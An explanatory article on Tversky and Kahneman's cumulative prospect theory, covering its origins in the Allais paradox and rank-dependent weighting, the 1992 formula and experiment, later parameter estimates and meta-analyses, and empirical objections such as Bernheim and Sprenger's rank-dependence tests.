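# Cumulative prospect theory: Tversky and Kahneman's rank-dependent model of risky choice

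## How does cumulative prospect theory value a gamble, and why does it weight cumulative probabilities?

Cumulative prospect theory is a mathematical model of how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes, such as lottery tickets, insurance policies and investments. It is a descriptive theory, meaning that it is meant to predict the choices people make, whether or not those choices are wise. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman presented it in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) as a revision of their 1979 theory. They call each option a prospect, which is a list of possible outcomes, each paired with a probability or an event, as in "$100 if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing". The theory assigns every prospect a number, V, and predicts that people prefer the prospect with the higher number.

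To calculate V, the theory treats outcomes as gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually the status quo. A value function v converts each gain or loss into a subjective value, which the theory then multiplies by a decision weight. In older theories, the weight was the outcome's probability. Here it also depends on the outcome's place in the order from best to worst, a property called rank dependence. This change was meant to fix a defect in the 1979 theory, which was itself meant to fix a defect in the theory before it.

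### Expected utility and the Allais paradox

Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put into its modern form in the 1940s, multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the products. Utility can rise more slowly as wealth grows, which explains why most people would refuse to stake half their savings on a coin toss. The theory uses probabilities unchanged, so raising the chance of winning a prize by one percentage point adds the same expected utility whether the chance goes from 10% to 11% or from 99% to 100%.

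Maurice Allais published a counterexample to expected utility theory in 1953. In its usual version, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function is consistent with both choices. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to exceed 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires the opposite.

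Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern among 156 money managers, in choices where the payoff depended on the next day's move in the Dow Jones index. Of these, 68% preferred a sure $25,000 to a prospect that would pay $25,000, nothing or $75,000. Both options paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points. When the experimenters replaced that shared payment with nothing, 77% chose the option that could pay $75,000. Fifty-three percent of the managers made both choices, which violated expected utility.

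Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, attributed such choices to a tendency to underweight merely probable outcomes relative to certain ones. Their model, original prospect theory, replaced the utility of wealth in the expected utility formula with a value function. This function is normally concave for gains, so that each further dollar adds less, commonly convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains. The model also replaced the raw probabilities with a weighting function that raises low probabilities and lowers moderate and high ones.

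### The trouble with weighting outcomes one at a time

The 1979 rule transformed each outcome's probability separately, regardless of the outcome's rank. Kahneman and Tversky made an exception for prospects that were certain to bring some gain or certain to bring some loss. For these, they treated the smallest amount as riskless and weighted only the additional gain or loss. Separable weighting applied to all other prospects, and it can rank them absurdly.

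The weighting function for gains that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, w+, turns a probability of 5% into about 0.132 and a probability of 10% into about 0.186. Two separate 5% chances therefore weigh 0.263 together, far more than a single 10% chance. Under the 1979 rule, with the 1992 value function, a prospect that offers a 5% chance of $100 and another 5% chance of $99 has a value of about 15.1, while a 10% chance of $100 has a value of about 10.7. Their certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that a person finds exactly as attractive as each prospect, are $21.80 and $14.80. The first prospect is thus valued $7 higher, even though it differs from the second only in paying $1 less on half of the winning chances.

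This violates stochastic dominance. One prospect dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every outcome level and a better chance of reaching some. The plain 10% chance of $100 is as likely as its rival to pay at least $99, and twice as likely to pay $100. Hardly anyone who saw the two side by side would choose the dominated one. The 1979 theory dealt with the problem by assuming that people discard transparently dominated options before evaluating the rest, but this did not change the values it assigned to the prospects.

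The error grows with more outcomes. Peter Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, considers a lottery with 100 equally likely outcomes. One is 0, and the other 99 range from 1.00001 to 1.00099. Each 1% chance receives a weight of about 0.055, more than five times its probability, and 99 such weights add up to about 5.5. The certainty equivalent is 6.9, more than six times the best prize in the lottery. Wakker concludes that separable weighting cannot work for both few and many outcomes. A weighting function steep enough near zero to explain why people buy lottery tickets will overvalue any prospect whose probability is split among many unlikely outcomes.

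### Quiggin's solution

In 1977 Jagdish Handa proposed a model with separable weighting in the *Journal of Political Economy*, but its formula violated his own axioms. The journal received many comments on the error and published one, by Peter Fishburn. John Quiggin, then a civil servant in Canberra working on an honours thesis, had submitted another. In *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty*, Quiggin (2022) recalls that trying to correct Handa's model led him to the remedy of making an outcome's weight depend on its rank as well as its probability.

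Quiggin published the result in *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982), which motivates the idea with a wage-earner whose income is equally likely to be any amount, to the cent, from $20,000.01 to $21,000.00. The wage-earner also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning a contest for a job that pays $1 million a year, the same as the probability of earning exactly $20,439.72. Quiggin argued that it seems reasonable for the person to give the million more weight than one unremarkable wage among thousands, even though the two are equally probable. Separable weighting must give them the same weight because it depends only on each outcome's probability.

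His formula ranks the outcomes and applies the transformation f to cumulative probabilities, the running totals along that ranking. An outcome's decision weight is the amount by which f rises when that outcome's probability is added to the total. Because f starts at 0 and ends at 1, the weights sum to 1 however many outcomes the gamble has.

Starting from the best outcome in the earlier example, the method gives the $100 prize a weight of 0.132 and the $99 prize only the increase from 0.132 to 0.186, about 0.055. The value of the prospect falls to 10.69, below the 10.72 for the plain 10% chance of $100, so the dominating prospect now has the higher value. Adding up the value in layers shows why the method never values a dominating prospect lower. The chance of getting at least $99 contributes 0.186 × v($99), and the chance of getting the last dollar as well adds w+(probability of $100) ×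 [v($100) − v($99)]. A dominating prospect has at least as high a probability of reaching each level, and w+ never falls as probability rises, so none of its layers can be smaller. The method also lowers the certainty equivalent of Wakker's lottery, to about 0.90.

Quiggin also assumed that f(1/2) = 1/2, so the function leaves a probability of one half unchanged. This was a by-product of his axioms, which limited the usual independence condition of expected utility to 50–50 mixtures of ranked prospects. Later versions of the theory dropped the restriction, and in the 1992 function w+(1/2) is about 0.42. By Quiggin's own account, the 1982 derivation of the formula from the axioms was incorrect. Quiggin and Wakker (1994) showed in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* that a minor modification of the axioms repairs it.

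### When nobody knows the probabilities

Most uncertain choices do not come with stated probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg observed in 1961 that people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on an urn with red and green balls in unknown proportions. Suppose a person has no preference between the colours in the unknown urn. If that person's beliefs were ordinary probabilities, each colour would have probability 1/2, and the two urns would be equally good bets.

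David Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, dropped the requirement that the numbers attached to events be additive. Such a measure, called a capacity, assigns 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, and it never decreases when an event is expanded to include more outcomes. For the unknown urn, a person might have W(red) = 0.4 and W(green) = 0.4, while W(red or green) = 1. The two separate values sum to 0.8, and the 0.2 shortfall reflects a reluctance to bet on either colour.

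To average outcomes using capacities, Schmeidler used the Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet had developed in the 1950s. The best outcome's weight is the capacity of its event. Each lower outcome's weight is the increase in capacity when its event is added to those with better outcomes. If red pays $10 and green pays $5, red has a weight of 0.4 and green has the remaining 0.6. If the payments are swapped, red's weight becomes 0.6, although nothing about the urn or the person's beliefs has changed. Schmeidler thus arrived at rank dependence by way of unknown probabilities. Wakker treats his discovery and Quiggin's as independent, and dates the first version of Schmeidler's paper to 1982, the year of Quiggin's article. When the probabilities are known, Schmeidler's method with a capacity of the form W(A) = w(probability of A) is the same as Quiggin's.

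### The 1992 formula

Tversky and Kahneman kept the reference point and the value function of 1979 and took over the cumulative weights, which they applied to gains and to losses separately. They assume that a person first frames a choice, by settling what counts as a gain or a loss, and then values the framed prospects. For framing they had no formal theory. The valuation goes as follows:

1. Rank the outcomes from worst to best and separate the gains from the losses. An outcome equal to the reference point has a value of 0.
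2. Work through the gains from the best one down. The weight of a gain x is w+(probability of x or better) − w+(probability of better than x).
3. Work through the losses from the worst one up. The weight of a loss x is w−(probability of x or worse) − w−(probability of worse than x).
4. Multiply each outcome's value by its weight, add up the gain side and the loss side, and add the two sums to get V.

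For events without known probabilities, two capacities, W+ and W−, take the place of w+ and w−, and the steps stay the same.

So far the functions could have many shapes. For numerical work Tversky and Kahneman chose a power function for value:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

The parameter λ measures loss aversion, the greater impact of a loss than of an equal gain. The power form is not arbitrary: within the theory it is the only one under which multiplying every outcome of a prospect by some factor multiplies the certainty equivalent by the same factor. For the weights they used a function with a single parameter:

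w+(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

and the same expression for w−, with δ in place of γ. The median estimates from their experiment with 25 graduate students were α = β = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69.

With these numbers, the weighting function is steep at both ends and shallow in the middle. A rise in probability from 0 to 10% adds 0.186 to w+, and a rise from 90% to 100% adds 0.288, but a rise from 30% to 40% adds only 0.052. Tversky and Kahneman explain this shape by diminishing sensitivity, the principle that a change matters less the further it is from a boundary. For probability, the boundaries are impossibility and certainty.

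The same steepness makes the Allais choices possible. They require the step from 99% to certainty to add more weight than the step from 10% to 11%, and on the median function it adds about ten times as much. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. With prizes of $1 million and $5 million, the risky option still has the higher value in both choices under the median parameters, because $5 million has about four times the value of $1 million. These parameters produce the paradox only when the larger prize is at most about one and a half times the smaller. The general shape of w+ therefore accounts for the paradox better than the median parameters do.

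### A worked example

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the formula with a game of dice. A player rolls once, receives the number shown in dollars if it is even, and pays it if it is odd. The outcomes are thus −$5, −$3, −$1, $2, $4 and $6, each with a probability of 1/6, and the average result is a gain of 50 cents. Their paper leaves the answer in symbols. The median parameters fill it in:

| Outcome | Difference that gives the weight | Decision weight | Value v(x) | Weight × value |
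|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | w+(1/6) − w+(0) | 0.239 | 4.84 | 1.155 |
| $4 | w+(1/3) − w+(1/6) | 0.097 | 3.39 | 0.329 |
| $2 | w+(1/2) − w+(1/3) | 0.085 | 1.84 | 0.156 |
| −$1 | w−(1/2) − w−(1/3) | 0.105 | −2.25 | −0.235 |
| −$3 | w−(1/3) − w−(1/6) | 0.119 | −5.92 | −0.702 |
| −$5 | w−(1/6) − w−(0) | 0.231 | −9.27 | −2.140 |

The gains contribute 1.64 and the losses −3.08, so V ≈ −1.44. The median player would turn the game down, and would find it about as bad as a sure loss of 60 cents. Although all six faces are equally likely, the $6 prize and the $5 loss each get a weight above their probability of 0.167, and the four intermediate outcomes each get a weight below it. The player rejects the game because of loss aversion. With λ = 1 and everything else unchanged, V would be about +0.27 and the player would accept.

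The game also shows how the theory differs from the standard rank-dependent utility that grew out of Quiggin's work. That model has no reference point. It applies one weighting function to all six ranked outcomes, so the weights must add up to 1. In the notation of the 1992 theory, this means that w−(p) = 1 − w+(1 − p). With the same w+, the $5 loss would then have a weight of 0.363 instead of 0.231. In cumulative prospect theory, w+ and w− are independent, so the weights of a prospect that mixes gains and losses can add up to more or less than 1. In the dice game they add up to about 0.875.

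The 1992 formula can never favour a dominated prospect, so the theory no longer explains why people sometimes choose one when the framing hides the dominance. Tversky and Kahneman, who had documented such choices in 1986, acknowledged this limitation.

### What the formula demands of a person's choices

It is hard to tell from the formula for V alone which patterns of choice would contradict it, so Tversky and Kahneman supplied axioms, with Wakker's help. Some of the axioms, common to most theories of this kind, are that people can compare any two prospects, have transitive and continuous preferences, and prefer more money to less.

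Independence is the condition that separates expected utility from cumulative prospect theory. Suppose that two prospects pay the same amount if a particular event occurs. Expected utility requires that changing this shared amount never reverse the preference between them, and the Allais choices violate this rule. Cumulative prospect theory keeps independence only for prospects that rank the states of the world alike, which Schmeidler calls comonotonic. Two prospects are comonotonic if one never pays more in a first state than in a second while the other pays less in the first than in the second.

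Allais's choices fall outside the restricted rule. Each choice can be described as a draw from 100 tickets, where 89 carry the shared payment, ten can win $5 million and one is left over. The risky option in the first choice pays $1 million on the 89 tickets and nothing on the leftover ticket. The 11% chance of $1 million in the second choice pays nothing on the 89 tickets and $1 million on the leftover ticket. Those tickets therefore have opposite payoff rankings in the two prospects, so a person who makes the usual choices does not violate any of the theory's axioms.

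The other distinctive axiom, double matching, concerns prospects that mix gains and losses. If two prospects have equally attractive gains and equally unattractive losses, a person must find the whole prospects equally attractive. In the dice game, if odd numbers cost nothing, a flat payment of about $4.70 for any even number is as good, on the median parameters, as the payments of $2, $4 and $6. Double matching requires a player who agrees to remain indifferent between the two once the odd numbers cost money again. This is a substantial demand, because it means that the appeal of the gains cannot depend on the losses that come with them.

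Tversky and Kahneman proved that if one rank-dependent formula describes a person's choices among pure gains and another describes their choices among pure losses, then cumulative prospect theory describes all of that person's choices if and only if those choices satisfy double matching and the restricted form of independence.

A second theorem relates the theory to expected utility and rank-dependent utility through a condition on how choices reveal the spacing of outcomes. Suppose a person's choices about one state of the world show that the step from $10 to $20 is worth more to them than the step from $50 to $60. Under expected utility, their choices about any other state cannot show the reverse. Rank-dependent utility rules out this reversal only among prospects that rank the states alike. Cumulative prospect theory rules it out only when, in addition, all four amounts are on the same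 side of the reference point.

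## What did the 1992 experiment find, and have its parameter estimates held up?

The axioms barely constrain the shapes of v, w+ and w−, so Tversky and Kahneman ran an experiment to measure them. Their subjects were 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford with no special training in decision theory. Each attended three one-hour sessions, several days apart, and received a flat $25. The gambles were hypothetical.

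On a typical trial, a computer displayed a prospect, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, along with its expected value and seven sure amounts. The student chose between the prospect and each sure amount. The computer then offered seven more amounts, closely spaced around the point where the student had switched. The experimenters took the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest amount rejected as the certainty equivalent. Students never had to name a price, which matters because people generally state a higher minimum selling price than their choices imply.

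The main set had 56 two-outcome prospects, half gains and half losses, with amounts up to $400 and probabilities from 1% to 99%. The evidence on loss aversion came from eight other problems, most of which mixed gains with losses.

### The fourfold pattern

Four of the 56 prospects show the main result. The last column gives the theory's prediction with the median parameters.

| Prospect | Expected value | Median certainty equivalent | Prediction |
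|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 |

The students valued the unlikely gain above its expected value and the likely gain below it. For losses they did the opposite. They would have paid more than $5 to avoid a 5% risk of losing $100, but they preferred a 95% risk of losing $100 to a sure loss of, for example, $90. They were thus risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses, and risk averse for likely gains and unlikely losses. This combination is called the fourfold pattern.

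Tversky and Kahneman classed outcomes with a probability of 10% or less as unlikely and those with a probability of 50% or more as likely. They found risk seeking in 78% of responses to unlikely gains and 87% of responses to likely losses, and risk aversion in 88% of responses to likely gains and 80% of responses to unlikely losses. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. The other three were mostly risk seeking when a loss was unlikely.

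Individual answers were noisy. When students valued the same prospect again in a later session, the two sets of certainty equivalents had an average correlation of only 0.55. A student's risk aversion over likely gains was also almost unrelated to their risk aversion over likely losses, so caution was not a general trait.

In standard rank-dependent utility, w+ determines w−, so a person who gives an even chance of a gain a weight below one half must give an even chance of a loss a weight above one half. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that all 25 students gave both a weight below one half, which conflicts with that theory. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 1992 weighting function cannot give an even chance a weight above one half at any parameter value.

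The median student valued an even chance of winning $100 at $36, and found an even chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $42. If value is roughly proportional to money over this range, the even chance of winning has a weight of 0.36. Rank-dependent utility then gives the even chance of losing a weight of 0.64, which predicts an equivalent sure loss of $64 rather than $42.

### Unknown odds and real money

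The Dow Jones problem gave no probabilities, yet 53% of the money managers violated independence. Their choices imply that removing one event, a rise of 30 to 35 points, mattered more when it made a sure gain uncertain than when it made an uncertain gain less likely. The capacity W+ must therefore be steep near certainty, as w+ is for known probabilities.

Tversky and Kahneman repeated the design with 98 Stanford students, who chose between bets on the margin of a football game against Berkeley. A randomly selected tenth of the students were paid according to one of their choices. The most common pattern, chosen by 46% of the students, again violated independence. Regret theory explains Allais's paradox by the regret people expect to feel if the other option would have paid more. But it implies independence when the same events determine the payoffs of both options, so these results also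 count against regret theory.

Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata had tested the effect of large stakes at Beijing University, where students in the best-paid condition earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. On average, these students still priced a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value. But they showed little risk aversion for moderate and high probabilities, which Tversky and Kahneman attributed to the use of selling prices instead of choices. The study is good evidence that people still overweight small chances when real money is at stake. It is weaker evidence about likely gains, and it did not include losses.

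### Two other weighting functions

Many later researchers replaced the 1992 weighting function because its single parameter, γ, controls both how flat the curve is in the middle and where overweighting turns into underweighting. Lowering γ flattens the middle and also lowers this crossover point, where w(p) = p, from a probability of about 0.34 at γ = 0.61 to about 0.28 at γ = 0.5. Fehr-Duda and Epper (2012), in *Probability and Risk*, add that for γ below 0.279 the function is no longer increasing everywhere, so a better chance of a prize could get a lower weight.

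Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, proposed

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α).

When α = 1, the function leaves probabilities unchanged. The further α falls below 1, the more the curve overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. It always crosses the line w(p) = p at 1/e, or about 0.37, because −ln p equals 1 there and 1 raised to any power is 1. Prelec designed the function to fit another of Allais's findings, that many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 98% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 0.98% chance of $5 million to a 1% chance of $1 million, although the second pair only divides both probabilities by 100. A two-parameter version, w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α), lets the crossing point move, because raising β lowers the whole curve.

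The other common choice is the log-odds function:

w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ].

It takes the odds of an outcome, p/(1 − p), raises them to the power γ and multiplies them by δ. γ measures sensitivity to probability. When γ is 1, a person responds fully to changes in the odds, and at lower values the curve is flat in the middle and steep at the ends. δ sets the curve's height. A higher curve amounts to optimism for gains, since it adds weight to the best outcome, and to pessimism for losses.

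### The estimates since 1992

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave people in 19 countries the choice problems from the 1979 paper and largely reproduced the original patterns. This shows that the 1979 majorities were not due to chance, but it does not confirm the 1992 parameter estimates, because a majority for one option is compatible with many values of α, γ and λ.

Those values have to come from studies that fit the functions to data. Fehr-Duda and Epper estimated the two-parameter Prelec function for Swiss students they had tested with Adrian Bruhin in 2006 and for a representative sample of German-speaking Swiss adults. In *All over the map*, l'Haridon and Vieider (2019) elicited certainty equivalents from 2,939 students in 30 countries and paid them for one randomly chosen decision.

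Two meta-analyses cover many of the other estimates. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates of value curvature and probability weighting from 166 papers, with about 52,000 subjects. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ from 150 articles.

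The parameters of different weighting functions are not directly comparable, so the last two columns of the table show the certainty equivalents of a 5% and a 95% chance of winning $100, calculated from each set of parameters.

| Source | Evidence | Value exponent, gains | Weighting function, gains | λ | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 25 US students | 0.88 | 1992 function, γ = 0.61 | 2.25 | $10 | $77 |
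| Fehr-Duda and Epper | 118 Swiss students | 0.96 | Prelec, α = 0.51, β = 0.96 | – | $17 | $81 |
| Fehr-Duda and Epper | 308 Swiss adults | 0.86 | Prelec, α = 0.42, β = 0.87 | – | $20 | $75 |
| l’Haridon and Vieider | 2,939 students, 30 countries | 1 (assumed) | Prelec, α = 0.60, β = 0.91 | 1.94 | $17 | $86 |
| Imai and colleagues | 812 estimates | 0.67 | Log-odds, γ = 0.68, δ = 0.98 | – | $4 | $82 |
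| Brown and colleagues | 607 estimates | – | – | 1.96 | – | – |

The shape of the weighting function has held up best. Imai and colleagues put average sensitivity at 0.68, with a 95% credible interval of 0.66 to 0.70, and calculate a 99.2% probability that a new study would find a value below 1. About 8% of the published estimates exceed 1, but these tend to be imprecise. Mohammed Abdellaoui found the same shape in 2000 with a method that doesn't assume a formula. The result applies to stated probabilities. When people have to learn the odds by sampling, many studies have found that they underweight small probabilities rather than overweight them.

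Distortion seems to be greater when the money is hypothetical. In the meta-analysis, sensitivity was about 0.11 lower in studies with hypothetical money than in those with real money. But hypothetical studies often use much larger stakes, so the lack of real payment may not be the cause.

The 1992 estimates for the value function have held up less well. The average exponent for gains is 0.67, which implies far more curvature than the 0.88 of 1992. Combined with the average weighting function, it makes a 5% chance of $100 worth about $4, less than its expected value of $5, so the model no longer predicts risk seeking for unlikely gains. The calculated values of likely gains are similar in every row.

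The method of measurement probably accounts for part of this. Imai and colleagues found that lists of sure amounts, similar to those of 1992, yield value exponents about 0.25 higher and sensitivity about 0.17 lower than simple choices between two gambles. Both differences favour risk seeking for unlikely gains. An average over all methods may therefore not describe any actual group of people, so a complete set of parameters from one comparable study would be better for prediction than a set of averages.

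The theory cannot explain such an effect, since it assumes that preferences do not depend on how an experimenter elicits them. The meta-analysis cannot prove that the method causes the effect, because studies with different methods also differ in other ways. But Ranoua Bouchouicha and colleagues (2024) presented identical choices in both formats, and Imai and colleagues regard the results as support for a causal effect of the format on sensitivity.

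### How large is loss aversion?

Brown and colleagues found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. The 1992 estimate is slightly above that range. *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (Healthcare Economist, 2024) lists lower figures from smaller collections of studies: 1.31 for 17 studies of financial lotteries, and 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, for 33 studies of consumers' brand choices.

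Many people are not loss averse, even though the average estimate is near 2. Chapman and colleagues (2024) classified about a quarter of the people in college-age laboratory samples as gain-seeking, meaning that they weigh gains more heavily than losses, and found a considerably larger share in the general population.

Fehr-Duda and Epper complain that researchers now distrust any λ far from 2, even though the original figure of 2.25 came from 25 people's hypothetical decisions and had no standard error. That figure does not fit the median answers from 1992 very well either. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible gain was at least $202. With λ = 2.25 and the other median parameters, the formula gives about $274. A λ of about 1.7 would reproduce the $202 answer. Medians taken over separate parameters need not describe a typical person, which may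 explain some of the gap.

Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, raise a more basic doubt about whether laboratory experiments can measure λ. They gave 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students 100 choices each and paid them for one, with up to $500 at stake in the MBA students' loss problems. Since experimenters can hardly take subjects' own money, they first gave each subject an endowment and deducted any loss from it. Most subjects behaved as if they had subtracted the loss from the endowment and looked only at what they would take home. For such subjects the experiment contains no losses, so their choices can't be used to estimate λ. Rank-dependent utility described the choices best overall, although cumulative prospect theory did better when subjects had earned the endowment.

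This need not mean that people ignore losses outside the laboratory, where nobody gives them the money in advance. An endowment also doesn't always have this effect. l'Haridon and Vieider also gave subjects an endowment to cover losses, and their subjects still tended to seek risk when a loss was likely and avoid it when a gain was. However, they did not test how many subjects subtracted the losses from the endowment, so the two studies do not contradict each other outright. They do show that an estimate of λ from paid experiments depends on whether subjects accept the experimenter's reference point.

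### Why the parameters are hard to pin down

Different combinations of value function and probability weighting can explain the same answer. The median student valued an even chance of $100 at $36. A weight of 0.36 with a value function proportional to money would explain this, as would an undistorted weight of 0.5 with a value exponent of 0.68. The 1992 parameters, which give a weight of 0.42 and an exponent of 0.88, come close. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to vary the probabilities while holding the amounts fixed, and also vary the amounts, including prospects whose worse outcome is above zero. Even then, noise in the answers can make different combinations fit about equally well. For this reason, l'Haridon and Vieider assumed a linear value function, so their estimates of w include the effect of any real curvature in value.

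Errors in either function carry over to λ. For an even chance of a gain or a loss that a person is just willing to accept, and with value proportional to money on each side,

λ = w+(0.5) × gain / [w−(0.5) × loss].

The students demanded a possible gain of $202 to offset a possible loss of $100, which gives a λ of 2.02 if the gain and the loss have equal decision weights. With the 1992 weights and exponents, the same answer gives 1.7. L’Haridon and Vieider had only one mixed prospect per subject to estimate λ from, so each person's figure depends heavily on one answer.

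The choice of formula also complicates the estimates. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory functional menagerie*, points out that researchers must assume the theory's other functions to fit any one of them, so they can test the functions only in combination. In the 1992 weighting function, stronger distortion also lowers the crossing point, which looks much like more curvature in the value function. Fehr-Duda and Epper warn that this produces an artificial correlation between distortion and curvature.

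Imai and colleagues recorded how the studies differed, including their formula, method, type of subjects, rewards and continent. These differences account for about half of the variation in estimates of value curvature, but only about a fifth of the variation in estimates of sensitivity and of the height of the weighting curve.

### Differences between countries

Some of the variation is between populations. In all 30 countries of l'Haridon and Vieider's study, subjects were insufficiently sensitive to the probability of a gain, with α below 0.9. The height of the curve varied much more. American students overweighted probabilities up to about 0.3, as earlier studies suggest, but students in Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam overweighted even probabilities well above one half. They were therefore risk seeking for gains where the usual parameters imply risk aversion. Results for losses were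 less regular. The curve was almost straight in Guatemala and extremely flat in Cambodia and Nigeria.

Subjects in poorer countries were on average more willing to take risks with both gains and losses, but λ tended to be higher there. In the *Supplement to “All over the map”* (2019), Cambodia's λ is about 0.9 higher than the reference country's.

Marc Oliver Rieger, Mei Wang and Thorsten Hens had earlier surveyed economics students in 53 countries, using hypothetical lotteries. l'Haridon and Vieider object that this survey asked what people would pay for a chance of a gain. Paying for a lottery ticket makes a loss possible, so loss aversion affects the answers to questions meant to be about gains alone. The survey also had too few kinds of questions to estimate every parameter, so in their 2017 analysis Rieger, Wang and Hens had to assume the same one-parameter weighting function for gains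 and losses. This assumption rules out some of the differences that the 30-country study found.

In l’Haridon and Vieider's data, national income and a few other economic indicators explain a considerable part of the differences between countries, but gender, field of study and the other recorded traits explain little of the differences between individuals.

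## What are the strongest objections, and how have the theory's defenders replied?

All of these estimates depend on the 1992 formula being correct. Other researchers have tested the formula itself, and one of its firmest predictions fails. It predicts that people will never choose a dominated prospect, but the psychologist Michael Birnbaum found a simple way to get them to do so. In an experiment that he and Juan Navarrete published in 1998, one gamble paid $96 with a probability of 90%, $14 with 5% and $12 with 5%. The other paid $96 with 85%, $90 with 5% and $12 with 10%. The first gamble dominates the second because it is at least as likely to reach any given amount, and more likely to reach $14 or $96. About 70% of the students chose the second.

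With the median parameters of 1992, cumulative prospect theory values the first gamble at about $70.30 and the second at about $69.70. The 1979 rule, extended to three outcomes, gives $70.40 and $75.80, because it assigns the 5% chance of $90 a weight of 0.132, compared with 0.058 in the cumulative theory. The older rule therefore predicts the mistake, unless people notice the dominance and discard the worse option. Birnbaum explains the mistake similarly, saying that people give extra weight to a prize that the description lists separately. Wakker accepts that splitting an outcome into parts usually raises its total weight. But he points out that such effects violate every economic theory in which preferences are transitive and more money is better, so they don't favour any of prospect theory's usual rivals.

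### Does an outcome's weight depend on its rank?

Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested the feature that separates the 1992 theory from its predecessor. Take a gamble that pays X, Y or Z, where Y is greater than Z. Raise Y by a small amount m, then find the cut in Z, k, that makes the new gamble exactly as attractive as the old one. For small changes,

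k / m ≈ [weight of Y × v′(Y)] / [weight of Z × v′(Z)],

where v′ is the slope of the value function. Now change X, which is the same in both gambles. Under expected utility or separable weighting, this has no effect on k. Under cumulative prospect theory, it has an effect only if it changes the ranking. Suppose that X has probability p and Y has probability q. While X is above Y, the weight of Y is w+(p + q) − w+(p). When X lies between Y and Z, Y is the best outcome and its weight is w+(q). Nothing else in the equation changes, so the percentage change in k measures the percentage change in Y's weight.

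In the experiment, Y was $24, Z was $18, m was $5 and q was 0.3. X ranged from $19 to $34, and p was 0.1, 0.4 or 0.6. For p = 0.1, the median 1992 function gives Y a weight of 0.318 when it is the best outcome and 0.184 when it is the middle one, so k should fall by about 42% as X rises past Y. Bernheim and Sprenger calculated that standard parameters imply a fall of between 22% and 46%, depending on p. They observed changes between −3% and +3%, with 95% confidence intervals that exclude any change larger than 7%.

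A straight weighting function would also produce this result, because weights would then equal probabilities regardless of rank. To test this possibility, Bernheim and Sprenger varied the probabilities and kept the ranks fixed. The answers implied that the weighting function is about 19% less steep between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. The subjects therefore did distort probabilities, but the distortion did not depend on rank.

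This pattern fits separable weighting, but the result of a further experiment fits neither separable nor cumulative weighting. Bernheim and Sprenger split a single chance of receiving X into two chances half as large, one of receiving slightly more than X and one of receiving slightly less. Separable weighting predicts that the certainty equivalent will jump, and cumulative weighting predicts that it will barely change, but it dropped. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike gambles with more outcomes because they are harder to understand, a tendency they call complexity aversion.

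Most other experiments found the opposite. Wakker counts nine papers in which splitting an outcome mainly made gambles more attractive, three in which it mainly made them less attractive, and five with no clear direction. The drop in attractiveness is a problem for both versions of prospect theory, but it is too unreliable to base a replacement theory on.

### Trifles, cancellation and earlier tests

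Wakker mainly objects that the choices in the rank test hardly mattered to the subjects. The two gambles in each choice differed by $5 in one outcome and usually by a few dollars in another, and the subjects faced hundreds of such choices. Frank Ramsey had warned in the 1920s that bets for very small stakes are affected by people's "reluctance to bother about trifles". Subjects may therefore use a rule of thumb, such as ignoring X because it appears in both gambles. Anyone who ignores X will show no rank dependence, whatever their preferences are.

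Wakker, Ido Erev and Elke Weber also found no rank dependence in 1994. Weber and Britt Kirsner later traced the result to subjects cancelling, or ignoring, outcomes that the gambles shared, and found rank dependence when they prevented this. Bernheim and Sprenger had anticipated the objection that cancellation explained their own result. In a supplementary experiment they raised X and cut both Y and Z, so that the gambles had no outcome in common, and again found no effect of rank.

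Wakker also objects that the method requires the value function to be nearly linear over the amounts involved, whereas Bernheim and Sprenger claim that it works for any smooth function. Curvature would affect how exactly k measures the weights, but it cannot explain why k did not change, because a rise in Y's weight would have raised k however curved the value function was. Wakker himself considers linearity a reasonable assumption for such amounts.

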